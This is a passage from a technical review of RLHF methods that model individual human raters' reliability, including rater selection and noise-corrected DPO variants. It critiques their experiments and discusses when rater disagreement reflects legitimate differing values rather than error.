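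The paper tests the rule on simulated restaurant recommendations, with three features and 21 raters whose β ranges from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, choosing raters by the rule gave more accurate estimates of the weights than always asking the most rational rater, always asking a rater with β = 1, or asking at random. The rule first chose raters with a high β, whose answers quickly establish which restaurants are better. It later chose raters with a lower β, whose mistakes reveal how much better those restaurants are.

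The size of the rewards probably explains part of this result. The weights in the test range from −10 to 10 and two of the features range from 1 to 10, so a typical gap between two restaurants is about 30 points. Raters with β = 1 and β = 4 both judge such pairs almost perfectly, while the most informative β under the formula is 0.08.

Chatbot answers are harder to tell apart. If all pairs are equally hard, the InstructGPT contractors' agreement rate corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%, below the optimum of 92%. On such pairs, raters with one to two times the contractors' β would have provided at least as much information as they did. Less rational raters are therefore useful mainly on easy pairs, where only the size of the gap is in doubt.

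The advantage also depends on knowing β, because a rater's choices on a pair determine only the product of β and the gap. A wrong β can do more harm than a poor choice of rater. If an algorithm uses β = 3 for a rater whose true β is 1, it predicts 2.06 units of information from a gap of 0.2 but gets only 0.25. It also gives a mistake at a gap of 2 a probability of 0.25% instead of 12%, so it treats an ordinary mistake as strong evidence against the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that overestimating β damaged the learned reward much more than underestimating it, and they recommend erring on the low side when no good estimate is available. To calibrate β, they told people which reward to pursue and observed how well their feedback matched it, using four rewards with five answers each.

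### Choosing the pair as well

If developers can also choose the pair, they have less reason to ask a less rational rater. When the reward gap between the two options is zero, the information is β²/4, so the most rational rater is always best. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its method on the intuition that near-ties are the most informative pairs.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the pair and the rater together. Their reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from each answer. Their rule amounts to choosing the combination with the highest

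β_k²·p(1−p)·V

where V is the variance of the current estimate of the reward gap. A pair scores low if earlier answers have already determined its gap, so the rule spreads questions over everything the reward depends on. They allow β_k to vary by topic, and prove that even under this rule the most rational rater is not always the most informative.

In a simulation with 20 raters, 10,000 pairs and a budget of 1,000 comparisons, choosing the pair reduced error more than choosing the rater. The average error of the learned weights was 3.30 when both rater and pair were random. Choosing only the rater reduced it to 2.16, only the pair to 1.48, and both to 1.25.

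The ranking was different on PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings. Liu, Shi and Sun used each learned reward to pick the best of two to four answers, then looked up the score a person had given that answer. With questions chosen in batches of 50, the average score was 69.7 out of 100 when they selected both the pair and the rater, 69.3 when they selected only the rater, 68.4 when they selected only the pair, and 68.7 when they selected at random.

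This is weak evidence about choosing individual raters. The "raters" were 14 groups of people. PRISM usually records only one person's ratings of an answer, so it can't show how another group would have judged the same pair. Also, to estimate β, Liu and colleagues set it to 1 for every group on one of the 22 topics, which assumes that all groups judge that topic equally well.

### When to ask at all

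Asking a rater also takes time that the system could spend on its task. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, describe this trade-off with a model they call the hidden utility bandit. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, someone repeatedly chooses between "arms" whose average payoffs are unknown. The hidden utility bandit has three components:

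- items, each with a hidden reward r
- arms, each of which produces items with fixed but unknown probabilities
- raters, each with a rationality β_k and a fee.

At each step, the system either pulls an arm or asks a rater. If it pulls an arm, it sees the resulting item and earns the item's reward without seeing how large it is. If it asks a rater, it pays the fee and learns which of two random items the rater prefers, with the answer following the scaled model. The system aims to maximise total reward minus fees, with later steps counting for less.

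In the earlier example, whether to ask a rater depends on how many steps remain. The system is choosing between an option worth 5 and one worth either 8 or 2, and it gives up 5 points by using a step to ask. Even if the rater charges nothing and is always right, asking is worthwhile only if at least five steps remain, including the one used to ask. If the rater is right 88% of the time, at least six steps must remain.

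Looking only one question ahead can also be misleading. Suppose the safe option is worth 5.5 and the only available rater is right 55% of the time. One favourable answer raises the expected value of the uncertain option from 5 to 5.3, which is still below 5.5, so the question appears worthless. Two favourable answers raise it to 5.6, making the uncertain option the better choice.

Freedman and colleagues therefore plan several steps ahead. They treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden, in this case the rewards and the arms' probabilities. Their algorithm, Active Teacher Selection, represents its belief as a weighted collection of guesses about both. Before each step, it simulates many sequences of pulls, questions and answers, and picks the action with the best average result. Beyond a certain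 number of steps, it assumes that the system will keep pulling the arm that currently looks best. With enough simulations, its choice approaches the best one for its current belief, but nobody has proved how close it comes with a limited number.

In the first experiment, a system recommends conferences to a doctoral student. The items are three types of paper, the arms are three conferences with different mixes of these types, and the raters are three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. A conference with many good papers and some bad ones may be better or worse than one with only average papers, depending on the size of the gaps in quality between the types.

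Freedman and colleagues ran each algorithm 25 times on 20 such tasks, for 1,000 steps per run. For the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, the main baselines chose at random between trying a conference and asking a professor. They then used the middle professor's answers to pick one conference and chose it for the rest of the run. These baselines picked the best conference about twice as often as random choice would. Active Teacher Selection earned more reward than these baselines and learned the rewards more accurately. It asked fewer questions at the start but kept asking some throughout. When fees rose, it asked less often and took longer to find the best conference.

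The baselines' success is puzzling, since a professor with β = 0.01 prefers the better type of paper only 52% of the time, even at a gap of 8. Relying on this professor also put the baselines at a disadvantage. A version of Active Teacher Selection that decides when to ask but gets a random professor is a fairer test of choosing raters. This version earned less reward and pulled all three arms about equally often, so it usually failed to identify the best conference.

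The algorithm needs each rater's β_k. Freedman and colleagues estimate these values by having all raters compare the same pair repeatedly, which gives the ratios between them. In simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell the two raters apart but too rough to determine how informative the weaker one is.

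In the second experiment, Covid-19 tests take the place of human raters. The arms are vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine, and the items are the symptoms a patient shows. The system can check for infection with a symptom survey ($1.20), an antigen test ($42) or a PCR test ($62), listed from least to most accurate. Freedman and colleagues derived each test's β from published figures on how often it detects an infection.

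Active Teacher Selection identified the better vaccine with few tests. The baselines with a fixed testing period also identified it, but spent too much on tests. A baseline that assigned the arms at random and never tested anyone did not learn which vaccine was better, but because it paid no fees, it earned slightly more reward than Active Teacher Selection, which was meant to maximise reward.

### Choosing what a crowd judges

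Developers can also send every question to the whole crowd and choose only which questions to ask. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) does this for agents that already receive a reward from their environment, such as points in a game. After each episode, the agent estimates the probability that each of its moves was the best one available. It then requests feedback on the most uncertain moves. With four possible moves, uncertainty is highest at 25%, where the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Trainers label each selected move right or wrong, and the algorithm estimates the trainers' accuracy as the answers arrive.

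Erskine and colleagues simulated four trainers who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. One task was to control the blood sugar of virtual diabetes patients. The table shows how often their blood sugar was in the healthy range during training.

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random moves | Feedback on uncertain moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
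| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all, and choosing which moves to get feedback on added another 5 to 8 percentage points. In simple games, the benefit depended on the layout. On the most constrained map of a frozen-lake game, requesting feedback on uncertain moves raised the learning score from 19.1 to 26.4. In a taxi game with many good routes, it made almost no difference (209.8 against 209.2). Erskine and colleagues suggest that when several moves are acceptable, the agent may be uncertain which is best even though the choice hardly matters, so reducing that uncertainty does little to improve decisions.

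### What would have to change for language models

The algorithms in the restaurant and conference experiments update a probability for every possible reward, which is feasible for three features or three types of paper but not for a neural network. Freedman and colleagues suggest approximating the belief, for instance with a set of reward models (an ensemble) whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. Liu, Shi and Sun propose keeping their selection rule but replacing the fixed features with measures of how much the reward gap changes with each network parameter. In their later statistical review, Liu and colleagues caution that the quality of such local approximations has not been fully studied.

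Planning many questions ahead is also unrealistic when a model can produce an almost unlimited number of answers. Scoring each combination of answer pair and rater is more practical, especially if developers select questions in batches so that raters can work in parallel. In the simulation by Liu, Shi and Sun, choosing 100 comparisons at a time instead of one reduced computing time from 1,001 seconds to 18, while the average error rose only from 1.25 to 1.35.

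Estimates of how much selection helps vary across tests with language models, and these tests selected only which pairs of answers to compare, not which raters to ask. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on simulated human choices, using an ensemble to decide which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a conventionally trained model that had used 200,000. But their system also updated the language model and the reward model after every 64 choices, so selection accounts for only part of the reduction in labels.

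In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO and found that selecting pairs gave little or no gain over using random ones, although it made each cycle about 20 times as long. Their method selected the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest estimated reward gap. If those estimates are right, a reasonably rational rater's answers to such pairs reveal little, so methods that select pairs with similar estimated rewards might still beat random selection.

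A person who sees the same pair twice may remember the first answer, whereas a simulated rater chooses independently each time. With human raters, developers would therefore have to learn the size of a gap from many related pairs instead of from repeats. The available raters may also include language models. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that a selection rule must decide whether to ask a person or a model, and then which one. A model's answers may be cheap and consistent, but asking it more often does not remove its biases.

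If developers choose raters by their estimated β, a rater who makes a few early mistakes may receive no further questions, leaving no chance to correct a wrong estimate. Freedman and colleagues warn that if estimates of rationality correlate with education or cultural background, the system may ask some groups too rarely and lose their perspectives. They suggest auditing the estimates for such bias and setting fairness constraints on who receives questions. Developers could also assign a fixed share of questions at random, which would keep every rater's estimate up to date but make some answers less informative.

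## Do the trained systems get better?

To show that modelling raters separately improves the trained system, researchers need to compare training runs that differ only in whether the method uses rater identities. Most published comparisons instead test ordinary pooling against a method that both allows for mistaken labels and gives each rater a parameter. A shared error rate, like the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed, also allows for mistaken labels but doesn't need rater identities. Part of any gain over pooling could therefore come from allowing for mistaken labels alone.

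### Language models with one q per rater

Cao and colleagues tested their EM procedure on MultiPref, the dataset with 227 identified raters. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with ordinary DPO and with their version of it, then scored the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts. For each prompt, a language model judge compares the model's answer with a reference answer. The main measure is the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

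For Llama, this win rate was 29.7% before training, 36.7% after DPO and 41.1% with a q_k for each rater. For Mistral, the figures were 21.1%, 28.8% and 31.8%. When Cao and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a different judge, the gains over DPO were 4.1 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, so the improvement does not depend on a single judge.

The paper's headline gain of 7.0 points comes from another experiment, on UltraFeedback-based comparisons without rater identities, where all labels shared one q.

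| Training data | Model | DPO | With noise correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, one shared q | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.5% | 7.0 |
| UltraFeedback, one shared q | Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 44.1% | 3.3 |
| MultiPref, one q per rater | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% | 3.0 |
| MultiPref, one q per rater | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% | 4.4 |

The average gain was 5.2 points with a shared q and 3.7 points with one q per rater. These averages come from different datasets, so they do not measure the value of knowing the raters, but they show that noise correction can produce gains of this size without rater identities. Cao and colleagues do not report the control needed to measure that value, a run on MultiPref with one shared q, in their main results or appendices. They do note that a pool of raters can be treated as a single rater with the pool's average reliability. In the correctness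 model this is exact when all raters judge similar pairs, so a shared q might have produced much of the gain on MultiPref.

The closest thing to such a control is label smoothing, which trains on both possible rankings of the two answers, with the same fixed pair of weights for every label. Cao and colleagues tried it on the UltraFeedback data with DPO and three related losses. Their method had a higher length-controlled win rate than label smoothing in six of eight comparisons and a lower one in the other two. They don't report this comparison on MultiPref.

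The 7.0-point gain also depends on the settings. Cao and colleagues tried eight combinations of starting value and rate of change for q, and used the best one in their main experiments. The other seven gained between 1.6 and 4.9 points over DPO, or 2.8 on average. Since they compared the settings on the same benchmark they report, some of the best setting's advantage is probably luck.

Since most estimates of q_k on MultiPref ended close to 1, the method treats most raters much as DPO does. For a rater with q = 0.98, a label that the model gives a probability of 0.2 has a gradient weight of 0.72, compared with 0.80 in DPO. The improvement therefore probably comes from the minority of raters with low estimates, or from early training, when every q_k was still near its starting value. Only the first would be a benefit of modelling raters individually, since a shared q could also provide the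 smoothing in early training.

### Language models trained on settled labels

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* tested RGPO on the same dataset with the same Llama model. RGPO estimates the labels by EM, drops ties and gives disputed pairs less weight. The baseline was DPO trained on the winners of an unweighted vote, also without ties. Compared with this baseline, RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.55% to 38.30%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, from 43.70% to 46.60%. With a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval 2 rate rose from 50.82% to 51.95%, but the Arena-Hard rate fell from 78.20% to 77.10%.

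The paper also tested parts of the method separately on Llama.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on unweighted votes | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| The same without unconfident votes | 36.08% | 45.20% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| Estimated labels only | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Full RGPO | 38.30% | 46.60% |

Most of the gain comes from the estimated labels, the part of RGPO that models raters. Compared with the unweighted vote, these labels may change the winner of some pairs, and they raise the share of ties from 12% to 29%, which removes a further 1,753 pairs from training. Dropping disputed pairs might help even without modelling the raters.

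To test this, the paper removed the votes that MultiPref's raters had said they were not confident in or had guessed, and trained with DPO on the rest. This filter achieved about a fifth of RGPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and about half on Arena-Hard. The paper concludes that RGPO does more than remove low-confidence samples.

The filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 votes (4%), too few to settle the question. The extra ties in RGPO remove 1,753 whole pairs, which have about 7,000 votes in total. A fairer control would drop the same number of pairs, choosing those with the closest unweighted votes. Another would run EM with one confusion matrix for all raters, which could also turn disputed pairs into ties but would not use the raters' identities.

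The results on HelpSteer2, where a label's position stood in for its author, strengthen this doubt. If the gains depended on knowing the raters, they should have been smaller there, but they were larger. With DPO, the gains in length-controlled win rate were 3.0 points for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen, compared with 2.8 and 1.1 on MultiPref. The paper sees the HelpSteer2 gains as support for using positions, but RGPO may simply have done less harm because it trained on 23% fewer pairs. Ordinary DPO on HelpSteer2 left both models with lower length-controlled win rates than they had before training.

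RGPO produced the largest improvements with SimPO, a method related to DPO that does not use a reference policy. On MultiPref, RGPO raised Qwen's length-controlled win rate from 73.09% to 80.05%. On HelpSteer2, SimPO alone cut Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back only to 26.1%. These results suggest that RGPO can make an unstable training method less harmful, but they give little evidence about whether it has identified good raters.

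Random variation may also be as large as the gain. RGPO divides its agreement score by a coefficient before converting it to a weight. Raising the coefficient from 2.5 to 3 lowers the weight of unanimous pairs from 0.69 to 0.66 and leaves the weight of evenly split pairs at 0.50. This tiny change raised the length-controlled win rate from 36.40% to 39.08%, almost as much as the difference between DPO and full RGPO. The paper marks RGPO's gains with Llama as statistically significant, but it lists a single random seed, so its tests cannot account for variation between training runs. The limited number of prompts also adds uncertainty. If each prompt counts as a plain win or loss, this alone produces a standard error of about 1.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 on Arena-Hard for a win rate near 40%.

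### Real workers of very different quality

Classification tasks provide a cleaner test, because the test items have known answers and no judge is needed. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, fine-tuned language models to choose among a fixed set of N labels, such as "toxic", "neutral" and "healthy". They assume that worker k gives a label with probability

w_k·P(label) + (1 − w_k)/N

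where P is the language model's own probability for that label and w_k is the worker's expertise. This extends the coin-toss model of Aczel and colleagues to more than two labels, and it too can ignore reversed workers but not learn from them. Training adjusts the language model and every w_k together by gradient descent.

Ghiasvand and colleagues used four datasets with labels from real people. The raters judged whether a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack (WikiAttack), how toxic a Wikipedia comment is (WikiToxicity), whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SentPolarity), and which emotion a Reddit comment expresses (GoEmotions). The table shows the accuracy of a model with 250 million parameters when each method received all the labels.

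| Dataset | Pooled labels | Majority vote first | Dawid and Skene's EM first | Joint learning | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| WikiToxicity | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| SentPolarity | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| GoEmotions | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% | 70.2% |

The two columns for methods that choose one label per item before training provide the comparison missing from the MultiPref experiments. Both methods use the same labels and the same training, and differ only in whether the vote accounts for each worker's record. Accounting for it raised accuracy by 6.7 points on WikiAttack, 3.3 on WikiToxicity and 1.9 on SentPolarity, but lowered it by 1.0 on GoEmotions, whose trained raters were of similar quality.

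Joint learning added another 0.7 to 3.2 points on the first three datasets. When each item has only one label, so voting is impossible, it also beat pooling by 2.8 to 7.7 points on these datasets, including results from a larger model.

Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test a version with one shared w for all raters, but GoEmotions comes close. If all raters are about equally good, their estimated w_k should be similar, and the method applies nearly the same correction for random errors to everyone. That correction gained nothing on GoEmotions, although the model trained on true labels was almost 9 points more accurate, so there was plenty of error to correct. This suggests that the gains on the other datasets came from accounting for differences between raters, not from correcting noise in general. The evidence is indirect, because the correction could also have failed if people confuse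 emotions in ways that random guessing describes badly.

An ordinary team would probably gain less, because Ghiasvand and colleagues picked workers from the two extremes. For WikiAttack, they took the 150 workers who agreed least with the known answers and the 150 who agreed most, out of 4,048. They say they wanted a wide spread of expertise. Many projects screen out the worst workers before collecting most of their labels, which removes much of the difference in expertise that the method exploits.

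Joint learning was not always better than settling the labels before training. In simulations with three workers who were right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, Dawid and Skene's method, which settles the labels first, was ahead on four of five question-answering datasets after 200 training steps. After 2,000 steps, joint learning was ahead on four of the five. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that a model trained on settled labels eventually memorises their remaining errors, whereas joint learning keeps updating its estimates of the workers' reliability. The better choice may therefore depend on how long the developers plan to train.

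Another simulation appears to contradict the rule that reliable raters must outnumber reversed ones. It used PIQA, a set of two-answer questions about everyday physics. One simulated worker was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time, which makes them reversed. With pooling, the largest model (780 million parameters) was 26% accurate, so it had learned to give wrong answers. With joint learning it was 76% accurate, close to the 78% it achieved with true labels.

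The likely reason is that the language model could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the workers were judged against a model that started out mostly right. This protection is fragile. With the medium-sized model, accuracy was 66% when the workers' parameters could change quickly and 42% when they changed at a fifth of that speed, presumably because the model learned the wrong answers before those parameters had changed enough to discount the workers who gave them. With one good worker and nine reversed ones, accuracy was 44% even at a suitable speed. The protection may be weaker for a reward model for open-ended answers, which may start with less information about what the developers want.

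### Simulated robots with one reversed rater

Hosseini and colleagues tested signed trust on simulated robots, with four raters who each judged different pairs. Three raters were reliable and the fourth gave reversed labels. The baselines were PEBBLE, which pools all labels, and two methods designed to withstand bad labels, RIME and MCP. RIME screens for suspicious comparisons, while MCP blends comparisons to reduce the effect of wrong ones. Neither uses rater identities. All results are averages over ten random seeds.

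In the Sweep-Into task, where a robot arm has to push an object into a target, signed trust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. RIME levelled off at about half the success rate of signed trust, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. In Cheetah-Run, where a simulated animal has to run fast, signed trust reached a total reward of about 800, while the best baseline, RIME, reached at most 570. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced the reversed rater with a random one, every method learned and the differences shrank. Signed trust still finished closest to training on the true reward in Sweep-Into, but it started more slowly than RIME. In Cheetah-Run, it took the lead only in the second half of training.

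A short calculation explains this pattern. Pooled labels from three reliable raters and one reversed rater favour the first answer with probability

¾·σ(Δr) + ¼·σ(−Δr)

This is the correctness model with a shared q of 0.75. A method with that one parameter could learn the right reward from anonymous labels, as long as all raters judge similar pairs, but it would need many more labels. Knowing which rater is reversed gives, on average, 1/(2q − 1)² = 4 times as much information per label on close calls and 8 times as much at a gap of 2. If the fourth rater is random instead, knowing which rater it is gives only a third more information per label on close calls.

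The calculation also suggests two controls that Hosseini and colleagues do not report. The first is a run with a shared q, which would show how much of PEBBLE's failure is due to a lack of noise correction. The second is a run on only the three reliable raters' labels. Excluding the reversed rater would lose only a quarter of the labels, so reversing those labels should add much less than identifying the rater who gave them. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP were not designed for a rater who is consistently wrong. Signed trust also did better than the correctness model, and that comparison is fairer in this respect because both methods use rater identities.

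In a walking task with five raters, having a reversed rater instead of a third random one helped most, on average, when there were few comparisons. With 500 comparisons, a team of two reliable raters, two random raters and one reversed rater led to a total reward of 533, compared with 263 when a random rater replaced the reversed one. Across four such pairs of teams, the reversed rater added an average of 98 points at 500 comparisons and 36 at 1,000, and the advantage was gone by 3,000. This fits the idea that reversed answers are usable information. The result is less certain than the averages suggest, because each team was tested with only five seeds and one of the four pairs showed the opposite effect.

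### Weighted votes in simulated crowds

Chhan and colleagues compared their spectral vote with a majority vote on the same labels, so only the raters' weights differed. They trained simulated robots to walk or run, using simulated raters, most of whom were wrong 15% to 40% of the time. In most cases, robots trained on the spectral vote did better than those trained on the majority vote or on any single rater's labels. The advantage was clearest when the raters' error rates differed widely.

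Suppose three raters are right 85% of the time and four are right 60% of the time. A majority vote finds the better answer on 89.3% of pairs. Weighting each vote in proportion to 2q_k − 1, as the spectral method approximately does, raises this to 93.8% and removes about two-fifths of the errors. If all seven raters were equally accurate, the weights would be equal and the weighted vote would always match the majority vote.

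Chhan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They ran each method ten times and left out the two best and two worst runs, which makes the averages steadier but can hide occasional failures. Their simulated raters made mistakes independently of one another, as the spectral method assumes. Every rater labelled every pair, so a crowd of 15 used 15 labels on each pair. A joint method could have used those labels on 15 different pairs. The experiment shows how to combine labels that developers already have, but it doesn't test whether collecting so many labels per pair is a good use of money.

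### From small models to deployed systems

The language models in these tests have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems in use. Larger models might benefit more or less. In the simulations by Ghiasvand and colleagues, with one good worker and two bad ones, the average gain over pooling grew from 6.7 points at 80 million parameters to 17.3 at 780 million, partly because the larger model learned the bad workers' errors more thoroughly. But wrong labels may also have less effect on a model with more prior knowledge, so modelling the raters could help it less. The RGPO paper says RGPO's value for larger models remains to be tested.

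Extra training time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Cao and colleagues found that training took about 11% longer on average across four training losses and two models. The increase was 32% to 40% for SimPO, but there was none for some of the other losses. Rater parameters are not used after training, so they do not slow the finished system.

The automatic judges are a more serious limitation. A higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 means that a language model prefers the new answers, but rater modelling is meant to recover what people wanted. These can differ if the correction happens to favour a bias that the judge has. Neither MultiPref study had people judge the trained models' answers, or checked how well the models predict the choices of trusted raters whose labels they had not seen. The robot experiments avoid this problem because the true reward is known, but their raters follow formulas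 and each has a fixed reliability.

No leading AI laboratory appears to have reported training a model with separate parameters for each rater. The five methods tested here come from universities, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and a US Army laboratory. OpenAI's account of InstructGPT describes a pooled loss, but it dates from 2022, and companies do not have to disclose how they weight their raters' labels.

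## When is disagreement not error?

A user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat. Answer A sets out the arguments on both sides, and answer B takes a position. Of ten raters, six think a chatbot should stay neutral on moral questions, and four think it should take a position when the arguments favour one side. All ten read carefully. Over many pairs of this kind, each rater picks the kind of answer they prefer 90% of the time.

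The correctness model can fit these choices with q = 0.9 for the six and q = 0.1 for the four. Under the log-odds rule, a vote from a rater with q = 0.1 counts in reverse, so the four votes for B become four more votes for A, each with the same weight as the original six. The odds in favour of A are then 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. A method that keeps q at ½ or above would ignore the four votes, and the odds would still be 9⁶, or 531,441 to one.

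The trained system also becomes more one-sided than it would with pooling. Neutral answers win 58% of the pooled comparisons, which gives a reward gap of 0.32, so training with λ = 1 multiplies the odds of a neutral answer by 1.4. The scaled model gives the six raters β = 1 and the four raters β = −1. It fits a gap of 2.2, so the same training multiplies the odds by 9.

Held-out labels would not reveal the problem, just as they would not reveal a reward of the wrong sign. The model would be just as sure of B if the developer had happened to hire six people who wanted a position and four who wanted neutrality. Hosseini and colleagues, whose method learns negative values of β_k, warn that where values legitimately differ, "inverting a dissenting source could override valid preferences rather than filter adversarial feedback".

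*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated a milder version of this problem. It divided 150 raters into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, who held opposite opinions on some of 500 items. Each rater also had their own rate of answering at random. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related models recovered the majority's opinions well, but got more of the minority's wrong as the share of divisive items grew. One model, MACE, estimates how often each rater answers without regard to the truth. Its estimates of competence had a correlation of 0.58 with the raters' true competence, compared with 0.81 for a model that allowed each group its own right answers. A developer who relied on MACE could therefore mistake competent raters who disagreed for poor ones.

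### Careless raters and mild preferences

A low positive β_k is also ambiguous, because the rater may be careless or may feel a smaller reward gap than the others do. If most raters feel a gap of 2 between two answers, a careless rater who feels the same gap but has β = 0.5 picks the better answer σ(0.5 × 2) = 73% of the time. A careful rater with β = 1 who feels a gap of only 1 also picks it σ(1) = 73% of the time. Both would repeat their own choices equally often, so asking them twice doesn't distinguish them. Test questions with known answers might, because the careful rater should do well on those.

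Ghafouri and colleagues argue that models of this type cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference. They accept that someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, which developers can reasonably train on. But someone with no opinion can produce similar figures by responding to the wording or order of the answers. They examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% as answers without any underlying opinion, 32% as opinions formed on the spot, 9% as mistakes in doing the task, and one case as a genuine but unsettled view. One rater gave a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

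They based these classifications partly on the topic of the exchange. A greeting gives people little to have an opinion on, whereas a question about a role model gives them several things to weigh. A model fitted only to the choices lacks this information. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a Bradley–Terry model with parameters for each rater could account for all such variation. They reply that developers should treat the cases differently, discarding answers with no opinion behind them but keeping weak preferences.

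Weighting by β_k therefore also determines whose strength of feeling counts. In the scaled model, one rater with β = 1 outweighs three with β = 0.3 who vote the other way. This is sensible if the three are careless, but if they are careful people with mild preferences, the developer has decided that one strong preference outweighs three weak ones. A utilitarian might agree with that decision, but someone who believes in one vote per person would not.

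Even a utilitarian should hesitate to read β_k as strength of feeling, because noise in a rater's choices lowers it. A rater who applies a trivial preference without exception gets a high β_k, while one who cares deeply but finds the decision difficult may get a low one.

### Filters that remove dissenters

Many developers remove suspicious raters before they fit any model, usually with filters that flag people whose answers are unusual. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether such filters catch spammers or dissenters. They needed data in which several people had answered each question and the publishers had kept the spammers' answers. Of the 22 datasets they considered, two qualified: the safety ratings in DICES, where 19 of 123 raters were known spammers, and a survey in which 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers, answered questions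 about their jobs.

They ranked the raters with MACE, with average pairwise agreement, and with CrowdTruth, which scores raters by agreement but allows for ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest-ranked raters, a few at a time. Keeping everyone classifies 85% of the DICES raters correctly, since 85% are genuine. MACE and pairwise agreement beat this only when fewer than 10% of raters were removed, and did best at 2% to 4%, or two to five people. CrowdTruth soon did worse than keeping everyone as more raters were removed. On the survey, no method beat keeping everyone.

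Heavier filtering also moved the average answer away from that of the genuine raters and usually narrowed the spread of opinion, most of all with CrowdTruth. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that removing fewer than 5% of raters works best. This leaves most of the spammers in the data, but the filters could not have removed many more without also removing people who disagreed.

The filters failed partly because they were built on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers were statistically indistinguishable from genuine raters, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. On a question that divides people, someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with others fairly often, so a filter based on agreement would rate them as reliable. When pairwise comparisons are shown in random order, the answers of someone who always clicks on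 the left would look random, so filters may catch such spammers more easily, but they would still be unable to distinguish a dissenter from a bad rater.

The same caution applies to reliability weights, since a weight near zero effectively removes a rater. Fleisig and colleagues recommend judging raters by evidence other than their opinions, such as the time they spend on each item and their performance on test questions with unambiguous answers. A rater who favours answer B on the question about meat would pass both checks.

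### What anonymous comparisons leave out

If the four are not mistaken, a developer who wants a single system still has to combine their preferences with those of the six. One natural aim is to maximize the average reward across people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that nobody can learn the ranking by average reward from comparisons without information about who made them.

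Suppose six of ten people value A 2 points above B, and the other four value B 4 points above A. The average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so B is better on average. But the six pick A 88% of the time and the four pick it 2% of the time, so A wins 54% of comparisons. A would win the same share if all ten valued it 0.14 points above B, but then A would be better on average. Collecting more anonymous labels would make the estimate of the 54% more precise, but it wouldn't distinguish these two cases.

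In such cases, with enough data, ordinary DPO ranks answers by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative, a rule that voting theorists call the Borda count. This doesn't maximise the average reward, and the ranking depends on which alternatives the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
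|---|---|---|---|
| First group's reward | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group's reward | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average. DPO also ranks answer 2 above answer 1 when answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers in the data, but ranks it below answer 1 when answer 3 makes up 4%. To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in American opinion surveys. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner.

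A small amount of information about raters already helps. Shirali and colleagues show that it is enough to know which pairs of comparisons came from the same person. In the example with ten raters, two independent choices by one person both favour A 47% of the time. If everyone had the same mild preference, the figure would be 29%. People who agree with themselves more than with each other must differ in their preferences, and the size of the difference gives an estimate of V, the variance of the reward gap between people. Shirali and colleagues use it to correct the predicted share of votes:

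σ(average gap) + ½·σ″(average gap)·V

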